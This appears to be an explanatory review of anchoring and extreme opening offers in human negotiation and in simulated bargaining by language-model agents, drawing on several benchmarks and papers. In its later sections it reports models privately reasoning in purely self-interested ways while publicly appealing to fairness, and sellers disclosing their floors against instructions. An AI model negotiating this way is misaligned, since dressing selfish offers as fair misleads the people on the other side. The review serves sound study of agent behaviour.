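# Do language model agents use anchoring and extreme opening offers in negotiation?

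## How opening offers and refused requests influence people

In a negotiation, parties with different interests look for terms, such as a price, that all of them will accept. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now negotiate as agents for a person or firm, called the principal. The other party, human or model, is the counterpart. The opening offer is the first figure anyone names. A seller can open close to the price it expects to get, or far above it in the hope of a higher final price. A fundraiser faces a similar choice when deciding how large a donation to ask for first.

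Psychologists have studied these choices in people since the 1960s, and researchers who test language models borrow much of their vocabulary from that work.

### The terms of a price negotiation

Suppose a seller will take no less than $400 for a used bicycle, and a buyer will pay no more than $600. These limits are called reservation prices, and each side usually knows only its own. The prices between them make up the bargaining range, which many papers call the zone of possible agreement, or ZOPA. Any price inside it leaves both people better off than walking away. A negotiation that ends without a deal is called an impasse. Both sides lose out from an impasse only if a bargaining range existed. If the least the seller would take had been $650, walking away would have been the right result.

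Surplus share is the fraction of the bargaining range that one side captures in the final deal. For the seller, it is the price minus the floor, divided by the ceiling minus the floor. With a floor of $400 and a ceiling of $600, a price of $500 gives each side 50%, and a price of $560 gives the seller 80%. Some papers use a related measure with a different denominator, so scores from different papers are hard to compare without checking the formula. Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, divide the seller's gain by the distance from its floor to its target, the price it hopes for. In their set-up, the target is well above the buyer's ceiling, so a seller that captured the entire bargaining range would score only about 0.57.

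A concession is a move from one's last offer towards the other side's. A buyer's opening ratio is their first offer divided by their private budget, so a lower ratio means a more aggressive opening. A buyer with $600 to spend has an opening ratio of 0.70 if they start at $420 and 0.50 if they start at $300.

### Three tactics that people confuse

People who hear a number before making a judgement or an offer tend to end up closer to that number than they otherwise would. This is called the anchoring effect, and it does not require an extreme number or a refusal.

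An extreme opening, such as asking $700 for the bicycle, is an offer far beyond what the party expects to get and often beyond what the other side could accept. Such an offer may well anchor the buyer. It also gives the seller a lot of room to make concessions, which can raise the final price even if the buyer's judgement of the bicycle's value doesn't change.

Door-in-the-face depends on an event. The requester asks for something large, expects a refusal, gets one, and then retreats to the smaller request that was the aim all along. A large first number with no refusal and no retreat is not door-in-the-face. (Foot-in-the-door reverses the order: the other person grants a small request, and a larger one follows.)

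These tactics are easy to confuse because one negotiation can include all of them. A seller who asks $700 for a bicycle, hears "no" and drops to $580 has named a high number, left room to come down, and retreated after a refusal. If the bicycle then sells for more than usual, we can't tell why from the price alone.

### Anchoring and the first offer

The standard demonstration of anchoring comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants and asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number on the wheel. Participants then estimated the percentage themselves. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw the number 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the gap.

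Tversky and Kahneman attribute anchoring to insufficient adjustment, meaning that people start from the number they have and move away from it, but stop too soon. A rival account, selective accessibility, is that considering a number brings to mind reasons it might be right. Someone who considers whether a house might be worth $750,000 thinks of reasons why it might, and still has them in mind when naming a price. In HBS Working Knowledge's *When to Make the First Offer in Negotiations*, the psychologist Adam Galinsky gives the example of a high list price drawing estate agents' attention to a house's spacious rooms and new roof, and away from its small yard and old furnace.

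Neither account is secure. The subtitle of *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports no evidence that people adjust in one direction from an anchor. Another explanation, more charitable to the listener, is that people infer that the true value is probably near the number they are offered. This fits responses to a list price rather well, though it cannot explain responses to a wheel of fortune. It also fits the pooled evidence, in which the effect was weaker, or absent, when the anchor was a random number. That evidence comes from *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effects, which found an average of g = 0.825, where g is the gap between two groups measured in standard deviations and 0.8 counts as large. The most famous demonstration, with the wheel of fortune, therefore uses about the least favourable kind of anchor. An opening offer is more promising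 because it carries some information about the seller.

Galinsky and Mussweiler (2001), in *First offers as anchors*, tested anchoring in negotiations. In three experiments, whichever party made the first offer, buyer or seller, got the better outcome, and the first offer strongly predicted the final price. The advantage disappeared when the other negotiator focused on information that pointed the other way, such as the opener's likely limit or the negotiator's own target. This suggests that the effect depends at least partly on what people pay attention to.

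How big is the effect across studies? Orr and Guthrie (2006), in *Anchoring, Information, Expertise, and Negotiation*, pooled 19 results from simulated negotiations and found a correlation of 0.497 between the first number and the outcome. They translate this as roughly fifty cents on the final price for every extra dollar in the opening offer. The translation is loose. A correlation equals a slope only when opening offers and final prices vary by the same amount, and nothing guarantees that they do. Two experiments that Orr and Guthrie describe give a feel for the range:

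- Mock jurors who heard a lawyer request $100,000 in damages awarded about $90,000 on average, and those who heard a request for $700,000 awarded about $422,000. That is some 55 cents per extra dollar.
- Buyers of a used truck heard a tip about what a rival would pay for it. Raising the tip from $15,000 to $20,000 raised the price they paid from $18,110 to $19,733, or about 32 cents per dollar.

Opening offers influenced people slightly less when they had relevant knowledge or experience. The correlation fell to 0.38 when negotiators knew something about their opponent's position, and to 0.37 when they had relevant professional experience. Both figures come from only a few studies, and Orr and Guthrie note that the confidence intervals overlap.

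*The power and peril of first offers in negotiations* (Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues, 2025), a later and much larger synthesis, combined 374 effects from 90 studies with 16,334 participants. People who made the first offer did better than those who waited (g = 0.42), and people who opened ambitiously did better than those who opened moderately (g = 1.14). The correlation between opening offer and result was 0.62.

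These figures probably overstate the tactic's effect, because studies that find an effect are easier to publish than studies that do not. Petrowsky and colleagues ran seven checks for this bias. The advantage of merely going first was the least robust finding. Its four corrected estimates ranged from −0.13 to 0.32, and three were statistically indistinguishable from zero. The correlation between the size of the opening offer and the outcome remained at 0.37 or more, but it can be misleading because a seller with a better product will both ask for more and get more. Controlled comparisons of ambitious and moderate openings avoid that problem. Their corrected estimates stayed positive but dropped to between 0.32 and 0.56, the higher of which was not statistically significant. Together, these results suggest that the opening number matters, that its true effect is smaller than the uncorrected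 estimates, and that going first may be worth little in itself.

Making the first offer can be a disadvantage. A seller who doesn't know what an item is worth may open below what the buyer was about to offer. In the experiments reported in *When your anchor sinks your boat*, one side had perfect background information and the other had none, and each side did better when the other opened. *Open to offers, but resisting requests* found in five experiments that the opener's advantage also depended on whether the proposal came across as an offer or as a request. A request draws attention to what the listener has to give up.

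### What an extreme opening gains and what it risks

In the bicycle example, the seller's floor is $400 and the buyer's ceiling is $600. Suppose the buyer counters at $420 whatever the seller's opening offer, and the two then split the difference. If the seller opens at $580, they settle at $500, but if the seller opens at $700, which is above the buyer's ceiling, they settle at $560.

The extra $60 in this example comes entirely from the habit of meeting in the middle, which favors whoever makes the more extreme opening offer. None of it is due to anchoring, because the buyer's counteroffer is the same in both cases. If the high opening also pulled the buyer's counteroffer up to $440, the price would rise another $10, to $570, and only that $10 would be due to anchoring.

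An extreme opening may make the buyer leave. The seller gains $100 over the floor with the moderate opening and $160 with the extreme one. If the moderate opening leads to a deal 95% of the time, it is worth $95 on average, so the extreme opening is better only if it leads to a deal more than 95/160, or about 59%, of the time. The seller can therefore lose many buyers and still come out ahead, which may be why the tactic persists. But if the opening is above $780, the midpoint exceeds the buyer's ceiling and the rule produces no deal.

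A seller who opens at $700 and closes half the time earns $80 on average, less than the moderate seller. But the extreme opening looks more successful if we count only completed sales, because those close at $560 rather than $500. According to Petrowsky and colleagues, negotiation researchers have often left out impasses in this way. In studies that did count them, ambitious openings led to more impasses (g = −0.42, where the minus sign means a worse result for the opener). That estimate comes from only seven studies, but checks for bias did not overturn it.

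Petrowsky and colleagues tested whether people respond to an opening offer they could not possibly accept. Participants played the buyer of a pharmaceutical plant and could pay at most $25 million. A scripted seller opened at $21, $26, $31 or $36 million, so three of the four openings were over the limit. Higher openings drew higher counteroffers, and the effect was stronger on the last counteroffer than on the first. Higher openings also made buyers angrier, made them expect an impasse, and lowered their opinion of the relationship. Because the seller never lowered the price, the experiment measures how the opening affects counteroffers, not an agreed price.

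In the same study, buyers who faced a higher price reported thinking less about the plant's good points, the opposite of what would be expected if selective accessibility were at work. Petrowsky and colleagues speculate that anger interfered.

An extreme opening offer can make a later concession more attractive. Orr and Guthrie describe an earlier experiment by Korobkin and Guthrie in which participants imagined a dispute with the seller of a defective car. Everyone received the same final settlement offer of $12,000, but those whose opponent had opened at $2,000 were more likely to accept it than those whose opponent had opened at $10,000. The final offer looked more generous when compared with the lower opening. This contrast effect differs from anchoring in the narrow sense, in which people's judgments drift towards the first number.

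Almost all of this evidence comes from laboratories, classrooms and written scenarios. *How Low Should You Go?* (Schweinsberg, Petrowsky and colleagues, 2023) is the main exception, and it studied 26 million real negotiations on eBay. Lower first offers from buyers were linearly associated with lower sale prices, but their relationship with the risk of an impasse was curved, so some offers combined a good price with little risk. Across all products, the best opening offer was fairly moderate, at about 80% of the list price. It ranged from 33% to 95% depending on the item, the demand for it and how much the buyer minded losing it. These figures are percentages of the seller's asking price, not opening ratios.

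Damage that takes time to appear also doesn't show up in a one-off sale. *Winning a battle but losing the war* (2014) argues that the tactic can bring short-term gains but long-term losses, because resentful counterparts tell others, and people bargain harder against someone known for it. There is little evidence on these long-term losses, because 357 of the 374 effects that Petrowsky and colleagues collected came from people who would never deal with each other again.

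### Door-in-the-face

Cialdini, Vincent and colleagues (1975) named the door-in-the-face technique in *Reciprocal concessions procedure for inducing compliance*. They asked students at Arizona State University to take a group of young offenders on a two-hour trip to the zoo. Some students were first asked to volunteer at a juvenile detention centre every week for two years, and refused. Of the students who heard only the zoo request, 16.7% agreed, compared with 50.0% of those who had first refused the larger request.

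The result has held up, at least in its original form, even though only 72 students took part and such striking results from small samples often weaken when the study is repeated. In *Does social psychology persist over half a century?* (2021), Genschow, Westfal and colleagues repeated the procedure with 410 people on the University of Cologne campus. Their study was preregistered, meaning that they fixed their plan in advance. In *Do social psychology findings persist over time*, an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), Genschow writes that the pattern was almost exactly the one from 1975.

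The effect is much smaller across the wider literature. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) reviews the human research and reports pooled correlations of about 0.07 to 0.15, which means the technique explains at most about 2% of the variation in who says yes. Another synthesis that Jordan cites gives an odds ratio of 1.46. For the zoo trip, that would raise agreement from 16.7% to about 23%, well short of 50%. The zoo trip seems to be an unusually good setting for the technique, so replicating that result is weak evidence that the technique works as well elsewhere.

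Cialdini and colleagues explained the effect by reciprocity. The requester appears to have given something up, and the listener feels obliged to give something in return. Other psychologists favour contrast (the second request looks small beside the first), guilt over having refused, or a sense of social responsibility. Each explanation has some support, and fifty years of experiments have not settled the matter. According to Jordan's review, the effect reverses when a different person makes the second request, unless the first requester stays in the room. This roughly fits reciprocity, since the listener owes nothing to a stranger who has made no concession. It is harder to explain by contrast, because the second request should look small beside the first whoever makes it. But the effect also depends on the request serving a good cause, which seems to fit guilt or responsibility better.

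That last condition matters for haggling, because someone asking a higher price for a bicycle is usually not raising money for a good cause. The evidence for door-in-the-face is strongest for favours and charity, and it would be a mistake to assume the technique works in price negotiations without testing it there.

The technique can backfire. When the first request strikes people as excessive or illegitimate, they can be less likely to agree to the smaller one than if they had been asked only for that. Negotiators who spot the tactic also trust the other side less. A review by Thomas Feeley and colleagues, reported by Medical Xpress (2012), found the technique far better at getting people to agree to donate than at getting them to hand over the money.

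### Three questions to ask of a model

Human studies cannot tell us how a language model bargains, but they do show which questions to keep apart.

Experimenters can count how often a model makes extreme opening offers if they know the reservation prices and can tell an extreme offer from a merely optimistic one. The results may differ between an off-the-shelf model, used as released with no extra training in negotiation, and a model instructed to bargain hard or trained to make a profit.

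To show that an extreme opening moves the counterpart, a test must compare it with a more moderate opening against the same counterpart and count the impasses. A high price after a high opening is not enough. To show anchoring in particular, the test must also rule out simple splitting of the difference, which gave the bicycle seller an extra $60 without changing what the buyer believed.

A model selling an item may open with a high price for reasons other than influencing the buyer. It might ask $700 because it misjudged the market, because its principal told it to, because people who haggle in its training text start high, or because it expects the number to raise the buyer's offers. The seller may profit in all four cases, but only in the last is the model using the price as a tactic of its own. The reason bears on whether the opening offer counts as manipulation, and a record of prices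 isn't enough to determine it.

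## How off-the-shelf models open in simulated bargaining

Researchers who simulate bargaining give a language model a role, a counterpart and a private price limit (its reservation price), and record every offer. They set both sides' limits, so they know how extreme each opening offer is. Models in these tests open ambitiously, sometimes at prices the other side could never accept. It is much harder to show that the opening offer, rather than patience or a weak counterpart, produced the final price.

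### Sellers that open above the buyer's ceiling

*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced TERMS-Bench, a test in which 13 language models each completed 1,800 negotiations over price alone. Each model was the buyer in half of its negotiations and the seller in the other half, and it moved first in half of them. In two-thirds of the negotiations, some range of prices was acceptable to both sides.

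The counterpart is a computer program that follows fixed rules, with some randomness, to decide what price to offer, when to accept and when to walk away. A language model puts these decisions into words but cannot change them. Earlier tests such as NegotiationArena (2024) set one language model against another, so a good price could come from one side's skill or the other side's weakness. Here the counterpart is always the same program, so differences in the results come from the model under test.

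The instructions in TERMS-Bench told the models to concede gradually, and not to open so close to their own limit that they gave away surplus at once. A high opening offer therefore partly results from following these instructions, although each model had to choose the figure itself.

Extracts from four negotiations show what the models chose. In each, the model was selling, and prices could run from 0 to 100.

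| Model | Seller's floor | Buyer's ceiling | Opening offer | Final price | Seller's surplus share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.6 | 82.6 | 88 | 79 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 43.6 | 72.7 | 75 | 68 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.8 | 29.7 | 55 | 29.72 | about 1.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30.9 | 51.6 | 90 | no deal | 0 |

All four sellers opened above the buyer's ceiling, but by very different amounts. Claude Opus 4.6 overshot by 5.4 points, about a sixth of the bargaining range. GPT-5.4 overshot by 25 points, more than twice the width of its range, and GPT-4o-mini by 38. None of them knew the ceiling, so the overshoot alone doesn't show that they meant to exceed it.

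In the GPT-5.4 case, the agreed price of 29.72 was the most the buyer could pay, so the seller took the whole surplus under Zhang and colleagues' formula. They mistakenly report GPT-5.4's surplus share as about 0.0 and use the case to illustrate a model that drifts towards the other side's number.

They sort the 13 models into five styles. The percentages below are average surplus shares in the deals each model closed, in both roles.

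- **Anchor-and-hold** models open high and come down in small steps. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GLM 5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro belong here, with 64% to 72%.
- **Mid/balanced** models open more moderately and make one or two real concessions. This is the largest group: Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen 3.6 Plus, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5, with 61% to 64%.
- **Anchor-and-concede** models open high and give way quickly. Grok 4.20 took 61% and Doubao 2.0 Pro 52%.
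- The one **accepter**, GPT-5.4, makes many small concessions and more often ends by taking the counterpart's price. It took 54%.
- The one **refuser**, GPT-4o-mini, opens high, barely moves and gives up. It took 36% and closed only 52% of the deals that were possible.

This list doesn't prove that anchoring gets better results, because surplus share is one of the two measures that define the styles. The anchor-and-hold group's better results are therefore partly true by definition. The other measure is how often a deal ended with the counterpart accepting the model's offer, rather than the reverse. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma 4 31B both took 64.1% of the surplus but landed in different groups because the counterpart accepted Gemini's offer in 75.8% of deals and Gemma's in 74.1%.

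### Why a high opening pays in TERMS-Bench

Claude Opus 4.6 opened at 88, which it called "a fair starting point", then came down to 83 in the second round and 79 in the fourth, when the buyer accepted. Its surplus share was (79 − 49.6) / (82.6 − 49.6), or 0.89. Under the program's rules, the opening offer could not have raised the buyer's idea of the price.

The buyer's first price is its ceiling minus a partly random markdown. The seller's opening offer doesn't enter the calculation, even when the seller has moved first. Each later offer covers some fraction of the distance remaining to the ceiling. For a buyer of medium urgency the basic fraction is 26%, so after three more offers the buyer has given up about 59% of the original distance. The buyer concedes more slowly after large recent concessions from the seller, but the level of the seller's price has no effect on its offers. This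 buyer therefore cannot be anchored, and it doesn't split the difference, which was the other way a high opening could raise the price of the bicycle.

Opening high helps a seller because the rules forbid either side from retracting a concession, so the seller's price can't rise. A seller that opens at 60, for example, can't ask for 79 later. When the seller doesn't know the buyer's ceiling, opening at 88 keeps more prices available, since it can still come down to 60.

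The seller also loses little by waiting, because the buyer becomes more willing to accept as the rounds pass. Under the published formula, in a ten-round negotiation, a neutral buyer of medium urgency with Claude's ceiling of 82.6 accepts an offer of 79 with a probability of about 34% in the first round and 49% in the fourth. Dropping the offer to 66.1, the middle of the bargaining range, raises the first-round probability only to 53%. Even a seller allowed one offer would do slightly better with 79, which is worth 10.1 points on average, than with 66.1, which is worth 8.8.

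The buyer cannot walk away before the halfway round, and after that it leaves only if the current offer is above its limit. In the first round when it can leave, it has about a 5% chance of leaving if the offer is 5.4 points above its limit, and is almost certain to leave if the offer is 38 points above. A seller can therefore open at an absurdly high price without risking an exit, as long as it comes down to the buyer's limit by the halfway round.

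GPT-4o-mini did not lower its price. Its counterpart never walked out in 1,800 negotiations, and every failure to agree came from GPT-4o-mini's own refusals. Its poor record is therefore little evidence of whether extreme openings drive buyers away.

In the fourth round, Claude told the buyer that they were less than a dollar apart. If that was accurate, the buyer had already offered more than 78, and accepting that offer would have given Claude at least 86% of the surplus. Most of Claude's gain came from waiting while the buyer's offers climbed.

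Zhang and colleagues also compared negotiations in which the model opened with those in which the counterpart did. Surplus share varied about as much across models in both cases, with a standard deviation of 0.13 when the model opened and 0.12 when it moved second. They conclude that a model keeps its bargaining style even when it doesn't open. But the comparison doesn't show whether the size of the first demand matters, because a seller that moves second can still answer an offer of 40 with a demand for 88.

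### Buyers that aim for the seller's floor

Smaller and older models looked much weaker in a simulated house sale. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reused a scenario that other researchers had run with people. The seller asks $240,000 and will take no less than $225,000, while the buyer will pay up to $235,000. The bargaining range is therefore $10,000 wide, with its midpoint at $230,000. Four small OpenAI models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and o4-mini) each played both sides in 100 negotiations.

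As buyers, all four models had an "anchor" of $225,000, while people's anchors were close to $230,000. Shah and colleagues interpreted the models' figure as a failure to assert value or to work out how much room there was to negotiate.

This is hard to accept as a verdict on the buyer. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini settled at a median of $225,000, the seller's floor, which gives the buyer 100% of the surplus. The median deal gave the buyer 87% with o4-mini and 65% with GPT-4.1-nano, compared with 50% among people. If either side bargained badly, it was the seller, which was played by the same model. Shah and colleagues report that sellers played by three of the models often revealed their floor early, against instructions, and a buyer who knows the floor can reach it without a clever opening.

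The comparison with people has a problem of measurement too. To describe how offers moved, Shah and colleagues fitted a curve to each side's offers:

y = d + b tanh(ax − c)

Here x is the turn and y is the offer. The curve runs between d − b and d + b, so d is its centre. Shah and colleagues call d the anchor and describe it in their results as the first offer. But for humans, d is $230,500 for buyers and $229,500 for sellers. If those were first offers, buyers would have opened above the sellers' price and had nothing to haggle about, so the figures make more sense as the centre of each side's offers. In that case, the results don't show where people opened. A model whose offers rose through a centre of $225,000 would have started below the seller's floor, a more extreme opening than Shah and colleagues describe.

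People also had a good reason to gather around $230,000 even if they had no sense of where the middle of the range was. Both sides saw the sale prices of three nearby houses, which had sold for $124 to $125 per square foot. At that rate, a 1,846-square-foot house is worth almost exactly $230,000.

The figure of $225,000 may have come from the instructions. In a second set of runs, Shah and colleagues varied how urgently each side needed a deal and how good its alternatives were. The buyer's instructions gave a "target price" of $225,000, so a buyer that opened there was following its instructions. The seller's instructions set its floor at the same number. Shah and colleagues print the instructions only for these later runs, so the origin of the figure in the main experiment is uncertain.

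The later runs suggest that the numbers in a model's instructions can matter more than its bargaining position. Without the description of the house and the nearby sales, GPT-4.1-mini settled at a median of $225,000 in all six scenarios, whichever side was stronger. With that information, its medians rose to between $230,000 and $233,800. Sellers under pressure to sell still asked for very high prices. A human negotiator would normally ask for less when desperate, so this looks like a weakness. It supports Shah and colleagues' conclusion better than the buyers' anchors do.

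### Opening offers and final contracts

In Liang and Xu's *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a buyer and a supplier bargain over a quantity and a total payment. Each unit costs the supplier $30 and sells in shops for $60. Only the buyer knows whether average demand will be 80 units or 40, and the supplier thinks the two equally likely. The instructions explain how to calculate profits and how much value each side loses with every round of delay, but they don't suggest tactics or a target price. In the main experiment, nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba each bargained against copies of themselves, for a total of 2,160 negotiations.

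The correlation between the quantity in the opening offer and the quantity in the final contract was 0.911 when the buyer opened and 0.164 when the supplier opened. Buyers' opening offers therefore seem to be much stronger anchors than suppliers'.

Most of the gap arises because buyers know whether their demand is high or low and suppliers don't. With these costs and prices, the order that maximises joint profit equals average demand, which is 80 for a high-demand buyer and 40 for a low-demand buyer. Buyers opened at averages of 77.8 and 41.6 and finished near the right quantity. Two clusters of contracts, one around 80 and one around 40, would produce a very high correlation between opening and final quantities even if the opening offer had no effect on the final quantity. Suppliers opened at an average of 60.5 and then had to adjust up or down.

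Liang and Xu also give the correlations for each kind of buyer separately, which removes this confounder.

| | Buyer opens | Supplier opens |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity, all buyers | 0.911 | 0.164 |
| Quantity, high demand | 0.349 | 0.435 |
| Quantity, low demand | 0.310 | 0.269 |
| Payment, high demand | 0.687 | 0.725 |
| Payment, low demand | 0.628 | 0.478 |

Within each group of buyers, the great advantage of the buyer's opening quantity disappears. With high demand, the supplier's opening is the better predictor.

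Payment is the more relevant term for anchoring because every extra dollar moves from one side to the other, whereas both sides gain from getting the quantity right. The payment correlations are about as strong as the one that Petrowsky and colleagues found in people, but here too something else may affect both the opening offer and the final payment. The correlations pool nine models and four settings for the cost of delay. A supplier that loses little by waiting may ask for more and also hold out for more, and a larger order costs more in both the opening offer and the final deal. Liang and Xu did not assign moderate and extreme openings at random, so the correlations cannot show how much the opening itself changed the payment.

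The best hint that aggressive openings help comes from another 1,440 negotiations between the top models of different companies. Google's Gemini-3-Pro typically claimed between 82% and 92% of the surplus in its first offer. It had no advice to open high and no target price, so this is the clearest case in these three studies of an off-the-shelf model making an ambitious first offer on its own.

Gemini-3-Pro did best of the three models in both roles, averaging a 66.7% share as the buyer and 47.9% as the seller against GPT-5.2 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. As the buyer against a copy of itself, it got only 54%. GPT-5.2 tended to reason about fair splits. When selling, Qwen3-Max mostly added a margin to its costs and kept 27.3%.

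One would expect this pattern if an aggressive opening gains an advantage over a modest reply but not over another aggressive opening. However, Gemini-3-Pro also conceded less than Qwen3-Max when buying from a supplier under time pressure, and a reluctance to concede would raise its share whatever its first offer. Liang and Xu describe the link between its openings and its results but do not claim to show that the openings caused the results.

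### Role, turn order and choice of model

In TERMS-Bench, 12 of the 13 models took a larger share of their closed deals when selling than when buying. The median advantage was 3.7 percentage points, and Claude Opus 4.7's was 13.6. The three models with the largest advantage, Claude Opus 4.7, GLM 5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6, also opened highest when they sold and moved first, at 78 or more on the 100-point scale. In the main house experiment, by contrast, most of the surplus went to the buyer.

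These high-opening sellers lost some deals. GLM 5.1 closed every feasible deal as a buyer but 90.2% as a seller. Its advantage as a seller was 11.5 points across completed deals, but only 3.8 points when impasses were counted as zero. Human studies show a similar trade-off between better terms and fewer deals. But three models are too few to support a firm conclusion about openings, and these models also conceded slowly, which may have contributed to the results.

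It is unclear why sellers are bolder than buyers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that sellers may ask high in training text more often than buyers bid low, or that the limits of the price scale give the two roles unequal room for extreme offers. Their data fit both explanations.

The seller's advantage also doesn't hold everywhere. When models in the supply-chain experiment bargained against themselves, buyers took an average of 70% of the surplus with Alibaba's models, 50% with Google's and 40% with OpenAI's. Liang and Xu also cite a study by Hasija and Castillo (2025) in which buying agents outperformed supplying agents through anchoring. The result in the house experiment has simpler explanations, since several of the sellers revealed their minimum price and the buyers may have had that price as their target.

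Turn order made little difference in the supply-chain experiment, where buyers took 54.1% of the surplus when they opened and 52.8% when they didn't. The cost of delay accounted for 90% of the variation in surplus share that Liang and Xu could attribute to their design, and turn order accounted for practically none. This agrees with the human evidence on going first. It also fits the argument about TERMS-Bench, since a model that moves second can still make an extreme first demand.

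The choice of model makes a large difference, but a weak model isn't necessarily a soft negotiator, and its opening style can change completely with the task. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, behaved differently in each of the three studies. When selling the house, it usually gave in and settled at its minimum price. In TERMS-Bench, it asked for 90 and did not move from that number. In the supply-chain experiment, 36.2% of its agreements lost money for one side or the other.

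Zhang and colleagues claim that each model has a stable bargaining "fingerprint", but the evidence comes from bargaining against a single program. No model changed style across six versions of that program, from candid to hostile, but all six shared one set of instructions. A test with the same program, using real products and their Amazon price histories, ranked the models by surplus share in much the same order (a rank correlation of 0.90).

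Newer and larger models are more competent negotiators. All the models in TERMS-Bench except GPT-4o-mini closed at least 95% of the feasible deals. But more capable models don't always get a larger share of the surplus. GPT-5.2 took more than the weaker GPT-5-mini as both buyer and seller, while Qwen3-Max, another top model, was the weakest seller in contests between models from different companies.

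### Purpose and human counterparts

Instructions may explain some of these ambitious openings. The TERMS-Bench instructions discouraged timid openings, and those in some of the house negotiations gave buyers the number they opened with. Gemini-3-Pro received neither kind of instruction, but its offers alone can't show whether it opened high to influence the other side.

What models write about their offers is only weak evidence of their intent. Claude Opus 4.6 told the buyer that a price of 83 "reflects the real value here", although the item was abstract and had no market price. This sounds like an attempt to justify a number, but such phrases are standard in haggling, and a model could produce them without planning to shift the buyer's judgement.

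Liang and Xu had more evidence because they recorded the models' private reasoning as well as their messages. Gemini-3-Pro's reasoning directly addressed which side was better able to wait, so its openings were at least not careless. A second language model, used as a classifier, labeled 56.5% of all turns as combining a public appeal to fairness with purely self-interested private reasoning. Liang and Xu treat these labels as exploratory because no human annotators validated them. The labels also cover every stage of the negotiation, not just the opening, and a negotiator can call an offer fair for selfish reasons without using it as an anchor.

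No person bargained with a model in any of the three studies. In the house experiment, people bargained with other people, and models bargained with copies of themselves. In TERMS-Bench, the counterpart is a program, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it does not model human behaviour. Unlike the human buyers that Petrowsky and colleagues studied, the program doesn't raise its counteroffers when a seller opens higher, so TERMS-Bench could understate how much a seller would gain from an extreme opening offer to a person.

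A test against a programmed buyer could just as easily understate the risk of an extreme opening price. A human buyer can leave after the first absurd price, while the program has to stay until halfway through the negotiation. Real buyers also often have another supplier to call, but in the supply-chain experiment both sides got nothing if they failed to agree, and all 1,440 negotiations between different companies' models ended in a deal.

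## What happens when agents are told to bargain hard

When a person tells an agent to open high, the instruction explains the high offer, but it is still unclear whether it gets a better deal. The instruction raised prices a great deal in simulations where the buyers had no firm limit. It had no detectable effect of its own in a market where agents traded the real belongings of the people they represented.

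### Telling a seller to open above its target

Takenami and colleagues had pairs of language models negotiate over 161 items from a dataset of Craigslist haggling, including a stool and an apartment. Both sides received a target price. In the baseline condition, neither side received advice about anchoring. In the second condition, the researchers told the seller to use the anchoring effect and "offer a higher price than your target price at the initial stage". In the third, they also warned the buyer that the seller was doing this. Each condition had 322 negotiations, two per item, and the same model usually played both sides.

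The instruction contained no figure, so each seller chose its own opening offer. An earlier study by Xia and colleagues (2024) set the opening offer at a fixed multiple of the target price.

The seller's score is 0 at its floor and 1 at its target price, with the buyer's ceiling at about 0.57.

| Model on both sides | Baseline | Seller told to anchor | Seller told to anchor, buyer warned |
|---|---|---|---|
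| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4 | 0.37 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3 | 0.15 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.76 |

The differences between the three conditions were statistically significant for every model. For the apartment, where the seller hoped for $2,550 and the buyer for $1,530, the average effect of the instruction would be worth about $264 with GPT-4o and $450 with Llama 3. The effect was roughly 0.9 to 1.7 standard deviations, a range that includes the uncorrected figure of 1.14 for ambitious openings among people.

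Copies of GPT-4o negotiated over the apartment once without the instruction to bargain hard and once with it. Without it, the seller opened at $2,550, its target, and settled at $2,150. With it, the seller opened at $2,750 and settled at $2,450. The opening rose by $200 and the final price by $300. If the buyer had made the same counteroffer in both cases and the two had split the difference, the price would have risen by only $100. The larger increase could reflect anchoring, but the instruction may also have made the seller firmer throughout, since it came down by $300 instead of $400. The full set of results leaves the same uncertainty because the experiment compares two sets of instructions, not two opening prices from an otherwise identical seller.

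A more serious problem is that the buyers weren't told their ceilings. Takenami and colleagues worked out the floors and ceilings only to calculate the scores. The apartment's ceiling comes to $2,244, so the buyer who paid $2,450 went $206 over it. Even in the baseline condition, GPT-4o buyers paid slightly more than their ceilings on average. Once sellers had the anchoring instruction, the average price was over the ceiling for all four models. A person with $2,244 to spend would have walked away from that apartment. The score is also calculated from the agreed price, so it doesn't account for lost deals. The results show how far an instruction can push a buyer that has a target price but no limit, and they probably overstate what a seller would gain from a buyer that has both.

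Buyers seemed about as satisfied when the seller anchored, even though they paid more. After each negotiation, both agents answered 16 questions on a seven-point scale about the outcome, themselves, the process and the relationship. GPT-4o buyers rated the process 5.30 in the baseline condition and 5.42 under anchoring. Takenami and colleagues read 50 pairs of GPT-4o negotiations and found the buyer more satisfied under anchoring in 32 of them. They suggest that the buyer sees it as a success when the seller comes down from a high price. The people in Korobkin and Guthrie's car dispute showed a similar contrast effect. GPT-4 and Qwen2.5 buyers were slightly less satisfied under anchoring, but the drop was small compared with the extra they paid.

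### Warnings, reasoning and personality

Warning the buyer helped, but in negotiations between identical models it never cancelled the seller's whole gain. It cancelled 16% of the gain with GPT-4o, 49% with Qwen2.5, and somewhere in between with the other two models.

Takenami and colleagues then kept the same seller but replaced the buyer with a reasoning model (OpenAI's o1 or Alibaba's QwQ), which works through a problem at length before it answers. The figures below are the drops in each buyer's score from its own baseline when the seller anchored.

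| Buyer | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| o1 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| QwQ | 0.26 | 0.00 |

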